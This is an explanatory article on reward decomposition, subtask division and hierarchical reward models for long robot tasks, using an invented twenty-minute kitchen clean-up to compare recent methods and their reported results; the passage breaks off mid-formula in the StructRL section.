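# Reward decomposition and hierarchical reward models for very long robot tasks

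## Why a twenty-minute robot task is hard to score

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a score for each attempt. For lifting a cup, one point for success and none for failure is enough. Cleaning a kitchen takes longer and can go wrong in more places, so a single point at the end is a poor guide to what the robot should do differently. Reward decomposition builds the score from parts, usually one for each subtask, which is a piece of the task with a recognisable end. A hierarchical reward model is a learned model that estimates which subtask the robot is on and how far through it the robot is, then combines the two estimates into a single score.

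In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The policy is the learned controller that maps what the robot senses, mostly camera images and joint positions, to its actions. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task by a policy. A reward is sparse if it arrives only when the whole task succeeds, and dense if it arrives throughout the attempt. In a simulator, a few lines of code can supply a dense reward because the program stores the position of every plate. Those positions aren't available in a real kitchen, so researchers train a reward model, which scores a robot's behaviour, usually from camera images and a description of the task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods and finds that they produce quite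 different outputs, including a probability of success, a percentage of completion and a preference between two attempts. Engineers also use these scores outside training, to filter recorded data or to stop a robot that is failing.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy without a reward, by having it copy the actions recorded while people operated the robot. Many current policies start this way, including many vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is built on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and outputs text, but the VLA outputs robot actions instead.

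Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain in *StructRL* that cloning struggles on long tasks because it trains the policy mainly on situations the demonstrators got into, so a few small errors can take the robot somewhere it has little to copy from. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA by plain cloning on 200 hours of T-shirt folding. It succeeded in one of twelve trials when the shirt started flat and none of twelve when the shirt started crumpled. A policy trained only on the demonstrations that took under two minutes succeeded in seven of twelve flat trials but still none of the crumpled ones. Twelve trials is a small sample, but speed was evidently not enough to pick out the demonstrations worth copying, so a good score can help even cloning, which needs no reward, by identifying them.

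### One verdict for 12,000 decisions

In an invented example, a robot has twenty minutes to clean up a kitchen. It has twelve subtasks: open the dishwasher, load six dishes, add detergent, close the door, start the machine, put the leftovers in the fridge and wipe the counter. Tests of learned reward models with a stated duration run to about three to six minutes, so the methods are still proposals for a task this long. Policies have been tested on longer tasks than reward models have. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) ran its policies on kitchen tasks of up to fifteen minutes and graded the attempts against a rubric.

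At ten decisions a second, a twenty-minute task takes 12,000 steps. Suppose the task has twelve subtasks, each succeeds 80% of the time independently of the others, and the robot gets one try at each. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.8^12, or about 7%. That is one success in roughly fifteen attempts, or about five hours of robot time per success, excluding the time needed to put the dirty dishes back. At 95% per subtask, the whole task succeeds 54% of the time, and a success comes every 37 minutes. Training is supposed to raise the subtask success rate from 80% to 95%, but a sparse reward is less useful at 80%, because about 93 attempts in 100 score zero.

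Letting the robot try each subtask a second time would raise the success rate per subtask from 80% to 96%, and that of the whole task to 61%. Some failures, such as a broken plate, can't be fixed by a retry. An operator could also end each attempt at the first failure, which would cut the time per success from five hours to under two if the subtasks take equal time. Both remedies require detecting a subtask's failure when it happens, which can't be done by judging only whether the whole task succeeded.

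The calculation also covers only outright mistakes. Stanford's course slides, *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, add that long tasks are hard because the system passes through a very large number of states and has many opportunities to get stuck. In a kitchen, for example, Torne and colleagues report that a policy without short-term video memory may lose track of how long it has been wiping a surface and keep wiping indefinitely.

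A sparse reward also treats all failures alike. An attempt that finishes everything except wiping the counter scores zero, and so does one in which the robot never gets the dishwasher open. Over 100 attempts with an 80% success rate per subtask, each ending at its first failure, the robot would complete about 370 subtasks, about 290 of them in attempts that score zero. When an attempt succeeds, the single reward at the end does not show which of the 12,000 decisions helped and which were mistakes that did not prevent success. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes the general point that a success signal at the end cannot distinguish an action that moved the task forward from one that changed nothing or undid earlier work.

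Delay makes matters worse. Reinforcement learning usually aims at a discounted sum of rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and the discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A common choice is 0.99. A reward of 1 that lies 12,000 steps away is then worth 0.99^12,000, or about 4 × 10^-53. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is around 10^-45, so a computer would simply store zero.

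Different settings can make the distant reward shrink less. A discount of 0.9999 leaves it worth 0.30, but every estimate then adds up the randomness of thousands of later steps. Many VLAs also issue their actions in short batches. Yin and colleagues use batches of sixteen for one of their policies and count rewards batch by batch. Doing the same here would turn 12,000 steps into 750 and make the final reward worth about 0.0005. Neither change makes successful attempts any more common.

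The same calculation shows why a reward at the end of each subtask may still be too little. With γ at 0.99 and discounting applied at every step, a reward of 1 at the end of a 1,000-step subtask is worth only about 0.00004 when the subtask begins. This is one reason to estimate progress within a subtask as well as its completion.

Yin and colleagues grouped sixteen simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark by length in steps. They tested two VLAs, GR00T-N1.5 and π0.5, before and after reinforcement learning with a reward only for completing the whole task. The figures are success rates in per cent.

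| Policy | 800–1,000 steps | 1,000–1,400 steps | 1,400–2,900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.5, demonstrations only | 51.7 | 48.0 | 27.9 |
| GR00T-N1.5, after sparse-reward training | 60.3 | 52.3 | 25.1 |
| π0.5, demonstrations only | 41.0 | 46.4 | 32.9 |
| π0.5, after sparse-reward training | 43.0 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

Both policies do worst on the longest tasks. For GR00T-N1.5, sparse-reward training helps less as tasks get longer and slightly hurts on the longest, as expected from the arithmetic. For π0.5, the gain is two or three points at every length. The 2.8-point loss for GR00T-N1.5 was measured over 800 attempts before training and 800 after, so it could be due to chance, and the longer tasks may be harder for reasons other than length. The table is therefore good evidence that long tasks are hard for these policies, but only weak evidence that the sparse reward is the cause. The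 longest of these tasks also has only about a quarter as many steps as the kitchen clean-up.

Benchmarks for longer tasks often still score each attempt only as a success or failure. *MOST* (2026) introduces three simulated kitchen tasks that average between 3.6 and 4.1 minutes, and an attempt counts as a success only if the complete task condition holds, regardless of the stage the robot reached. This is a fair way to compare finished policies, but it is much less useful for training one.

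### Elapsed time as a progress label

Training a model to give a dense reward requires examples of partial progress with numerical scores, and scoring thousands of videos by hand is tedious. The most common substitute needs no manual labeling. It gives frame t of a successful T-frame demonstration the label t/T, the fraction of the run that has elapsed, so the labels rise from near 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last. A reward model then learns to predict this progress score from the images. Zhang and colleagues describe using time order in successful demonstrations as the most common fully automatic approach. *Event2Reward* (2026) still trains on time labels from successful segments, discarding anything after completion, but adds comparisons between observations without time labels.

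The substitute is reasonable for a short, uniform task, and Chen and colleagues grant that it may suffice for picking up a cup. But it relies on every run spending the same share of its time on a given part of the work, which doesn't happen in longer tasks.

Two successful runs of the kitchen clean-up can get different labels at the same point in the task. In one run, the operator loads quickly, puts the sixth dish in the rack after 6 minutes and needs 9 more to finish, so the label at that moment is 6/15, or 0.40. In the other, the plates are awkward and the operator reaches the same point after 16 minutes, again with 9 to go, so the label is 16/25, or 0.64. The dishwasher looks the same and the remaining work is the same, but the labels differ by 0.24, or nearly three of twelve equal subtasks. (A plain count gives 0.58 for both runs, since seven of the twelve subtasks are done.) Slowing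 a whole run by a constant factor would not change its labels, because dividing by the total time T cancels the factor. The labels become inconsistent when runs are slow in some parts and quick in others, as most human demonstrations are.

Real data show larger gaps than this invented example. Chen and colleagues found that a fully flattened T-shirt could receive labels anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening had taken, even though it is the same state for the purposes of the task. The demonstrations of the full fold last only one to three minutes. A twenty-minute task has more places to lose time, though the spread in labels may not grow in proportion.

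If a model cannot tell the two runs apart, the usual squared-error training teaches it at best to predict the average of their contradictory labels, here 0.52. If it can tell them apart, the result may be worse. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may then attribute the difference in labels to incidental cues such as texture, appearance or the speed of execution. It might learn, for example, to predict more progress whenever it sees a certain brand of plate.

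The label has a second defect, which appears within a single run. A policy learns from changes in the score, which should show whether the last few seconds helped. Over a window of H frames, the time label always rises by H/T. In a twenty-minute run, any ten seconds add 10/1,200, or about 0.008, whether the robot has just seated a plate or dropped one. Real progress is uneven. Pressing the start button takes a second and completes a whole subtask. Zhang and colleagues note that one event may complete a major subgoal, while searching or careful alignment can leave progress flat for a long time.

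Zhao and colleagues estimated how often a robot loses progress, which raw time labels cannot show because they never decrease. They used recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding cloth. For each frame, they found similar-looking frames in other runs and averaged their time labels, reasoning that errors of pace in separate runs should partly cancel. By this estimate, progress went backwards over a window of about 1.7 seconds for 13.4% of frames. The estimate is not a ground truth, since it depends on averaged time labels and image matching, but in the example they show, it falls when a slipping grasp puts wrinkles back into the cloth.

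The strongest argument for time labels comes from the same experiment, where the corrected scores still correlated at 0.98 with elapsed time. This is partly because the method allowed no correction larger than 0.3, but the broad trend of a successful demonstration is clearly upward, and the time label captures it. The errors are in the local changes, which a policy trains on.

*Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) states that time labels can work only if the scene at each moment of the task is distinguishable from the scene at every other moment. In its experiment on a mirrored sequence, where the same view carries more than one label, the trained monitor's predictions showed no correlation with the labels. The kitchen clean-up comes close to violating this condition in several places. The dishwasher door passes through the same positions when it opens and when it closes, and picking up the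 second dish looks much like picking up the fifth unless the rack is in view. According to *PACE* (2026), policies that follow a demonstration misidentify the current stage for the same two reasons: moments in different stages look alike, and the demonstration runs at a different pace from the robot.

Larger models and more varied data have not solved the problem. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, both specialised reward models and general-purpose VLMs, on real robot videos, and looked separately at attempts in which progress reversed or the task ended incomplete. On most of those attempts, nearly two thirds of the evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the actual state of the task. Not all of the 27 learned from time labels, so the labels cannot be the only cause. Most robot data also consist of videos in which later frames show more progress.

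Some difficulties would remain even with better timing. The robot can do the steps in many valid orders (the six dishes alone can be loaded in 720), but not in every order, and *RoboLongR* (2026) points out that an estimate of progress does not establish that the earlier prerequisites were met. A finished step can also be undone, as when a plate slides out of the rack after the robot lets go. The evidence for a step may also be hidden by the time it is scored, since camera images taken after the dishwasher door is shut do not show whether the detergent went in.

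### Splitting by subtask and splitting by criterion

"Reward decomposition" has two senses in the literature, which are used for different problems. The first is splitting a task into subtasks. The kitchen clean-up has twelve, including opening the dishwasher and loading each dish. The second is splitting the score by criteria such as speed, safety and tidiness, each of which applies to the whole attempt. Suppose a robot opens the dishwasher, slowly loads all six dishes without breaking anything, and then stops. It would complete seven of the twelve subtasks. Scored by criterion, it might get a low mark for speed, a full mark for safety and something in between for tidiness.

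Splitting a reward by criterion is common where people disagree about what good behaviour is, or where one number would hide a trade-off. Among the methods that Liang and colleagues survey, ReWorld scores generated videos of robots separately for physical realism, task completion, plausibility of the robot's body and visual quality, and Freeform Preference Learning collects human comparisons along axes that the annotators name themselves. The hard part is deciding how to weigh the criteria. Better vision can't determine, for example, how many seconds saved are worth a chipped glass.

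For a very long task, the important difference between splitting a reward by subtask and splitting it by criterion is when the feedback arrives. Splitting by subtask gives the robot its first feedback after a minute or two instead of after twenty. Separate scores for speed, safety and tidiness are more informative than a single pass or fail, but they still arrive at the end of the attempt. The two approaches can be combined. Yin and colleagues reward each completed subtask and make the reward larger when the robot finishes it quickly compared with the demonstrations. Work on long robot tasks mostly concerns splitting by subtask, so "reward decomposition" has that meaning from here on.

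## Dividing the task into subtasks

A good subtask is necessary for the task to succeed, and someone could recognise its end in the robot's camera images. Loading a plate meets both conditions. The images can show whether the plate is in the rack. "Reach for a plate" is a poor choice because a robot could reach repeatedly without loading one. Leaving out a necessary subtask can also reward the robot for incomplete work. For example, if adding detergent isn't listed, the robot can earn the full reward for running the dishwasher without any.

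Dividing a task into subtasks can greatly improve performance. When *IG-RFT* (2026) removed the reward for subtasks and kept only the one for the whole attempt, average success on parcel packing and drink shelving fell by 27.5 points, to 50%. Subtasks can also help when they are given to the policy as instructions. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026), a policy had an average success length of 7.35 steps when it received one subtask at a time and 1.50 when it received the whole instruction, even though it was trained for the second test on demonstrations that matched the full instructions.

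### The kitchen as a task graph

Some subtasks count only after the robot has finished others, which are called prerequisites. A task graph consists of the subtasks and their prerequisites. The graph for the kitchen clean-up is as follows.

| Subtask | Prerequisites |
|---|---|
| Open the dishwasher | None |
| Load a dish (six times) | Dishwasher open |
| Add detergent | Dishwasher open |
| Close the dishwasher | All six dishes loaded, detergent added |
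| Start the dishwasher | Dishwasher closed |
| Put the leftovers in the fridge | None |
| Wipe the counter | All six dishes loaded, leftovers in the fridge |

Without the leftovers and the wiping, there are 7! = 5,040 valid orders, because opening comes first, closing and starting come last, and the six dishes and the detergent can go in between in any order. When the other two subtasks are added back, the wiping must come after the last dish, and the leftovers before the wiping.

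In 4,320 of the 5,040 orders, a dish is the last thing to go into the machine, which makes it the eighth step. The wiping can come straight after it, after closing or after starting. These positions leave 9, 10 and 11 places for the leftovers, or 30 combinations. In the other 720 orders the detergent goes in last, so the wiping can also come just before the detergent, with 8 places for the leftovers. That makes 38 combinations. The total is

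4,320 × 30 + 720 × 38 = 156,960.

Without any rules there would be 12!, or about 479 million, possible orders, so the graph allows only about one in 3,000. If it doesn't matter which dish goes in when, 218 orders remain.

Suppose the reward instead follows one list: open, six dishes, detergent, close, start, leftovers, wipe. It rewards a subtask only if everything earlier on the list is done. A robot that puts the leftovers away first gets no reward for it, although about one in ten valid orders starts that way. Adding detergent before the last dish also gets no reward at the time, although 83% of valid orders do that. Training on this reward would teach the robot to leave food on the counter until the dishwasher is running. If the list also numbers the dishes, the robot would get no reward at the time for loading the nearest plate unless that plate was next on the list.

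Some rules in the graph are physical constraints and others are choices. A robot can't load a closed dishwasher. It can close the door while two plates are still on the counter, but the graph doesn't count that step as done. Unnecessary rules penalise good work, while missing rules reward work done too early, such as wiping the counter around a stack of dirty plates. Recordings of several people doing the task reveal unnecessary rules, because someone will break one and still finish properly. Missing rules are harder to find because they show up only in attempts that went wrong.

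### Divisions written by people

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) learns a dense reward for tasks with stages in a fixed order, so a person may not need to write much. For opening a cabinet door in simulation, the person supplies two yes-or-no tests: whether the gripper holds the handle and whether the door is open far enough. The hand-written dense reward for the same task has over 100 lines of code and ten candidate terms. Both tests are easy in a simulator, but in a real kitchen someone would have to detect the same events with cameras or touch sensors.

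People tend to skip steps that seem obvious, such as letting go of a plate. They also disagree about where a subtask ends. One annotator may end "load a dish" when the plate touches the rack, and another a few seconds later, when the gripper has moved clear of it. These disagreements are easy to see if two people independently mark the same dozen videos.

Recorded attempts are a better check for omissions, whoever wrote the list. If the robot completed every subtask but the attempt still failed, the list is missing something. If an attempt succeeded although one subtask was never detected, either the task doesn't need that subtask or the cameras can't show it.

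Dividing every new task by hand still takes work, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Mu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to suggest stages, and its suggestions closely matched their own for all their tasks. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies on both automatic and human divisions. For the automatic version, one model rewrote the instruction as a series of subgoals and another generated an image of each. For the human version, the researchers picked the goal images from the simulator. On their simulated tasks, such as pressing a button, the automatic version learned faster and ended with higher success, though its results varied more during training. The images differed along with the subgoals, so the comparison doesn't show that the language model divided the tasks better.

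### A language model with a description of the scene

An instruction such as "clean the kitchen" doesn't specify how many dishes there are. VLLR, the method in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), therefore gives its language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both the instruction and a scene graph. The scene graph is a structured description of the rooms and objects in the environment, including those the robot's cameras haven't yet seen. The language model returns an ordered list of subgoals.

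A VLM, Amazon's Nova Pro, then receives the list along with the current and previous camera images. It identifies the current subgoal and estimates progress through the whole task, from 0 to 1. Yong and colleagues chose Nova Pro after comparing several models on recorded attempts. In their example, a search for a laptop, Qwen reported success too early. The scores from CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text, didn't track progress at all.

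Nova Pro's estimates also jump about, so VLLR rewards only new highs. If p is the latest estimate and p̂ the highest so far, the rule is

p̂_new = max(p̂_old, p), reward = p̂_new − p̂_old.

Over a whole attempt, the rewards add up to the highest progress reached. Suppose the kitchen robot has finished seven of its twelve subtasks, for a progress estimate of 0.58, when a plate slides out and the estimate drops to 0.50. The robot gets zero reward for that step, and zero again for putting the plate back, which returns the estimate to 0.58. This rule stops a robot from collecting rewards by unloading and reloading the same plate, but it also doesn't penalize dropping a plate or reward recovering it.

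Under this rule, if the VLM wrongly reports 0.9 in the second minute, the robot earns no further reward until the estimate passes 0.9. After each attempt, VLLR therefore compares every estimate with the median of its neighbours, using a window of nine. It discards any estimate that exceeds the median by more than 1/K, where K is the number of subtasks (the margin would be 0.083 for the kitchen). This removes the 0.9 from a sequence such as 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2. If an error lasts through most of the window, it also raises the median, so VLLR doesn't discard it.

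Querying a VLM at every step is slow, so VLLR does it only for the first 200,000 steps of training runs that last 20 to 50 million. It uses the resulting reward only to train a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given situation. The policy then trains on the sparse reward, with a weight of 10, and a reward for "self-certainty", with a weight of 0.1. Self-certainty is zero when the policy gives all twenty possible actions the same probability and grows as it favours a few of them. The division into subtasks therefore affects only the starting point of the policy's training.

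The tests used simulated houses from the CHORES benchmark. VLLR raised the success rate for fetching an object from the pretrained policy's 14.0% to 70.7%. An earlier method, FLaRe, reached 65.2% with a sparse reward alone, so most of that gain didn't come from VLLR's additions. VLLR beat FLaRe by 2.6 to 7.4 points on the four tasks that the policy had seen in pretraining, and by 1.1 and 10.4 points on two that it had not seen. The next table shows the effect of each addition on three tasks. The figures are success rates in per cent, and those in brackets give a success less weight when the robot took longer than necessary.

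| Training | Find an object and pick it up | Find an object | Find an object by its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 65.2 (54.7) | 85.0 (67.6) | 79.7 (70.6) |
| Plus self-certainty | 69.2 (60.4) | 86.7 (76.6) | 89.7 (76.5) |
| Plus progress warm-up | 68.0 (63.8) | 87.1 (77.5) | 89.0 (77.1) |
| Plus both | 70.7 (63.2) | 87.6 (77.7) | 90.1 (78.2) |

The progress warm-up alone raises success by 2 to 9 points. When self-certainty is already included, the warm-up adds at most 1.5 points and slightly improves efficiency. No variant keeps the VLM's progress estimate but removes the list of subgoals, so we can't tell from this experiment how much dividing the task contributed. Fetching a mug also involves far fewer subtasks than cleaning a kitchen.

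VLLR's obvious weakness for the kitchen task is that its language model returns the subtasks in a single order. Asking for each subtask's prerequisites instead would suit the task better. The model may also add an unnecessary step, such as rinsing the dishes, or list only five dishes because the scene graph missed the sixth. Repeating the request several times and comparing the answers catches some of the unnecessary steps, but not the missing dish, which would be absent from every answer. Finding it requires checking the list against the actual counter. *StructRL*, the method of Yin and colleagues, filters candidate subtasks before rewarding any of them.

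### Boundaries found in demonstrations

An algorithm can try to divide demonstrations into subtasks by finding where one ends and the next begins. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) does this with 25 videos per task, without subtask labels or a record of the robot's actions.

Their method turns each video frame into a graph of the scene, in which each node is an object and each link is the distance between two objects. It leaves out the robot, whose arm moves all the time whether or not the task advances, and gives double weight to objects that have moved. A neural network then converts the graph into a list of numbers, z. Training pushes matching moments from different videos towards similar values of z, and also requires that a second network can recover the objects' types and positions from z. The reward is

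r = −‖z − z_goal‖ + 5 × (1 if a classifier detects the goal, otherwise 0),

where z_goal is the average of z over the final frames of the demonstrations. The first term is a distance, so it rises towards zero as the scene comes to resemble a finished task.

During a demonstration, this reward rises sharply when a box opens or a shoe lands inside, and changes little in between. GORDON places a boundary at each large change in slope, so nobody has to choose the number of subtasks beforehand. It then trains a separate reward and policy for each segment, and runs the policies one after another. Between segments, a motion planner moves the arm to the next policy's starting position.

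Protopapa and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with two or three subtasks each. The engineered rewards in the table use object positions taken directly from the simulator, and RoboHorizon uses a language model to divide the task and write the rewards. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task | One engineered reward | An engineered reward per subtask | RoboHorizon | GORDON |
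|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 0 | 62.5 | 48.2 | 95.0 |
| Put shoes in a box | 0 | 68.7 | 31.2 | 81.5 |
| Take shoes out of a box | 0 | 41.2 | 36.5 | 56.2 |
| Empty a container | 0 | 23.8 | 40.5 | 64.8 |
| Average | 0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 74.4 |

Two other learned rewards, XIRL and GraphIRL, scored zero on all four tasks when the tasks were not divided into subtasks. With either of these or the single engineered reward, the robot often completed the first subtask, such as opening the box, but got no further.

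GORDON's lead of 35.3 points over RoboHorizon is the weakest of these comparisons. The RoboHorizon figures come from its own publication, which used a different simulator, and Protopapa and colleagues confirmed on only one short task that the two simulators agree. The rise from 0 to 49.0% with engineered rewards is better evidence for dividing a task, because a person wrote the rewards in both cases. But the divided version also had a separate policy for each subtask and a motion planner between them, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward alone.

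GORDON's lead of about 25 points over the hand-divided version doesn't prove that it finds better boundaries either, because the rewards within each subtask also differ. Some of the lead may also be luck, since each figure averages only five training runs. On taking shoes out of the box, the averages and spreads for the first subtask are what one would get if one of GORDON's runs and two of the hand-divided runs failed completely. The gap on emptying a container is more convincing because it is much larger than the spread between runs.

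The ablations, which remove one component at a time, show that good subtask boundaries aren't enough. On putting shoes in a box, a robot trained with the distance term alone opened the box 86.4% of the time but placed the first shoe only 2.5% of the time, and it never completed the full sequence. With the classifier's bonus for finishing a subtask, it completed the full sequence 81.5% of the time. Leaving the robot out of the graph also helped the reward separate successful attempts from failed ones. Protopapa and colleagues measured this by dividing the total reward of successful attempts by that of failed ones. Because the rewards are mostly negative, a lower ratio means a clearer separation. The ratio was 0.63 without the robot and 0.76 with it. After they added errors of about a centimetre to the object positions, it was 0.58 without the robot and 0.99 with it.

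Those positions still came from the simulator. A camera system would have to track six similar plates while the arm blocks the view. Some kitchen subtasks also hardly move any object. Pressing the start button changes nothing in a graph that leaves out the robot, so GORDON would probably miss that boundary. Wiping the counter leaves the same objects in the same places. If half the demonstrators put the leftovers away first, training would have to match moments that occur in different orders.

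The main warning sign of a poor segmentation is that the boundaries are unstable. If the algorithm splits one video of the clean-up into seven segments and another into twelve, it is probably responding to something other than the task. A more direct check is to compare its boundaries with ones marked by hand in a few videos. Protopapa and colleagues compared their boundaries with the simulator's record of when subtasks ended, and the two agree closely in the three tasks they show.

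### How finely to divide

With too few subtasks, the robot goes a long time without a useful signal. Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) argue in *RMTL* that this happens even with a nominally dense reward. A common method uses a VLM to score how well each camera image matches a sentence describing the finished task. If the sentence describes a gripper lifting a cube, the score hardly changes while the gripper is still crossing the table, because none of those images look much like lifting.

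RMTL uses three hand-written sentences instead. They describe open jaws above the cube, fingers pinching the cube and the gripper lifting it. The VLM turns images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the score for each image is

r = 1 − ½‖P(x − e)‖²,

where x is the image's embedding and e is that of the active sentence. P keeps the differences that lie between e and a neutral sentence ("a robot gripper and a red cube on a table") and shrinks all others to a tenth. RMTL averages the score over six camera views. At first, a fixed rule chooses the sentence by the distance between gripper and cube, switching at 15 and 4 centimetres. Later, a small network makes the choice.

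In 1,000 simulated test episodes, the policy trained with a single sentence never succeeded. With three sentences and the learned selector, it succeeded about 98% of the time. With the distance rule, the success rate was 94% in the paper's results but 84% in its discussion. The selector could have increased its reward without improving the policy, because its reward was the score under whichever sentence it picked. A penalty for straying from the distance rule limited this, and the success test used the cube's actual position, so the gain looks real. But the task is to lift one cube in at most 40 steps, and the kitchen clean-up is 300 times as long. Training also began with the gripper close to the cube and gradually moved it farther away, which Ateş and colleagues consider essential.

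A coarse reward can also teach a robot to skip part of the task. In *FlowDPG* (2026), a robot has to open a case, handle a pod, close the case and put it down. The case looks much the same before the robot opens it and after the robot closes it. With a reward only at the end, the policy often put the case down without opening it, and completion of the sequence fell to 60%, below that of a policy trained by behavior cloning alone.

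*DrS* provides the most direct test of how the number of subtasks affects training. Mu and colleagues began with three stages for a simulated pick-and-place task: grasp the object, bring it to the goal and hold everything still. When they merged two of the stages, the resulting reward could still train new policies, but training took longer. When they merged all three, the reward could no longer train new policies. The exact boundary between stages mattered much less. Counting the object as "placed" within 10 centimetres of the goal instead of 2.5 made little difference to training, perhaps because the final test of success stayed the same.

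Dividing the task isn't always so decisive. When Zhou and colleagues removed the division from *MARVL*, the policies learned more slowly but eventually reached the same success rate. The tasks in this study are short, and the policies also received a reward for completing the task.

These experiments compare one subtask with two or three, so they provide little evidence about whether a kitchen clean-up needs twelve or forty. Splitting the handling of each dish into six parts (approach, grasp, lift, carry, place and release) would give the clean-up 42 subtasks and reduce the average time between completions from 100 seconds to 29. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward at the end of an average subtask would then be worth about 0.06 at its start, up from 0.00004. But each added boundary is another chance for the reward model to make a mistake. If it judges each boundary correctly with a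 probability of 98%, independently of the others, it judges all twelve correctly 78% of the time, but all 42 only 43% of the time.

Judging too early that a subtask has ended is especially harmful. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "stage leakage". Without a separate model to recognise the stage, the reward moved on to the next stage before the robot had a secure grip. More boundaries also mean more handovers, and after each one the policy has to start from whatever state the previous subtask left behind. In *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026), removing the memory that helped the robot through these handovers hurt performance more than removing the memory it used to carry out a subtask, which suggests that long tasks fail mostly at the handovers between subtasks.

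Small subtasks can also reward motion that achieves nothing. Zhou and colleagues found that a VLM often gives irrelevant movements small positive scores because the picture contains a robot and the right objects. These scores add up over a long attempt, so a robot may earn more reward by hovering near a plate than by risking a grasp. *MARVL* uses the scores from the first 10,000 steps to set a threshold, then pushes any score below it towards zero. A plot of reward against completed subtasks would reveal the problem, since the reward would keep growing while the number of loaded dishes stayed the same.

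A finer reward signal may help only a little. *AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards on ten simulated tasks: one for the whole task only, one for each completed subtask, and one for progress within subtasks. With a standard training algorithm, the success rates were 78.2%, 80.2% and 81.8%, in that order. With the paper's own algorithm, which limits how far a failed subtask lowers the credit for earlier ones, they were 87.8%, 89.4% and 89.0%. The last two figures are too close to separate, but changing the algorithm clearly raised success more than making the reward finer. Fading out the progress reward gave 89.6%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that fine rewards help a weak policy explore but later divert it from finishing the task.

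The reward and the policy can divide a task differently. *RoboLongR* trains its reward on segments fitted to each demonstration, while its policy uses a coarser set of stages shared by all demonstrations. Mean success was 31.8% with this arrangement, 29.8% when the reward's training examples also used the coarse stages, and 30.4% when the policy also used the fitted segments. These differences are small. In the kitchen, the same arrangement would let a policy work from the instruction "load the dishes" while the reward counted each plate.

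## Rewarding subtasks in a valid order

A reward for closing the dishwasher only after everything is loaded has to depend on what happened earlier in the attempt. Standard reinforcement learning does not provide for this, because it computes each reward from only the current situation, the action and the next situation.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) adds the missing history with a finite automaton, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events occur. This reward machine has a starting state and usually some terminal states that end the attempt. One rule gives the next state and another gives the reward, both based on the current state and the events that are true at this step. A separate labelling function converts the raw situation into events such as "has picked up the coffee".

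In the main example, a simulated robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine has three states: u₀ (no coffee yet), u₁ (carrying coffee) and a terminal state.

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Picks up coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| u₁ | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
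| u₁ | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Reaching the office in u₀ changes nothing, so the robot can't earn the reward by going straight there. The reward depends on the past only through the machine's current state, so ordinary learning algorithms still work if the policy receives that state along with its other observations. When the robot takes a step in u₀, the algorithm can also work out what the same step would have earned in u₁ and learn from both.

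For the kitchen clean-up, a reward machine needs one state for every combination of finished subtasks that the task graph allows. That makes 266 states, or 38 if the dishes are interchangeable. Drawing the machine by hand would be tedious, but a program can get the same result by storing a list of finished subtasks and checking that each new subtask's prerequisites are on it.

How useful a reward machine is depends on its rules. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier automatic methods derived the machine from a single plan, which may not be the best one. In the paper's example, an agent in a Minecraft-like world can build a bridge from wood and iron or from wood and grass. If the machine contains only the iron plan, the agent gets no reward for collecting grass, even when grass is close by and iron is far away.

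They instead build the machine from every partial-order plan. Each plan is a set of actions that reaches the goal, with rules about which actions must come before others. They prove that the best policy under this machine earns at least as much expected reward as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan, and it earned more in their three test tasks. But the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions. The kitchen task graph is one partial-order plan. It covers every valid order of its twelve subtasks, but it has no reward for washing the sixth dish by hand when the rack is full.

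### How StructRL computes its reward

StructRL, the method of Yin and colleagues, applies the same idea to VLAs. Before training, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) reads the task command and proposes subtasks. It receives no images or demonstrations. Each proposal has to pass two filters:

- **Verifiability.** A yes-or-no test on the simulator's state can detect completion. "Approach the box" fails because there is no obvious distance at which the robot has finished approaching.
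- **Progress.** Passing that test means the robot is closer to finishing the task. "Open the gripper" is easy to test, but it also happens in failed attempts.

Fixed rules then convert each remaining phrase into a test. For example, "Place the chicken in the bowl" becomes a check that the chicken is either inside the bowl or resting on it. The rules drop any subtask that is complete at the start, duplicates another or can't be timed reliably in the demonstrations.

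The language model also arranges the subtasks in ordered groups. The robot can do the subtasks within a group in any order, but it must finish the group before any subtask in a later group counts. Packing a lunch has three groups: open the box, add the chicken and the apple, and close the box.

During an attempt, the program checks for completed subtasks after each batch of actions. A subtask earns a reward only if all its prerequisites have already earned theirs, and only once, so repeating a subtask earns nothing extra. The size of the reward is

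λ = β / (1 + T/T_d),

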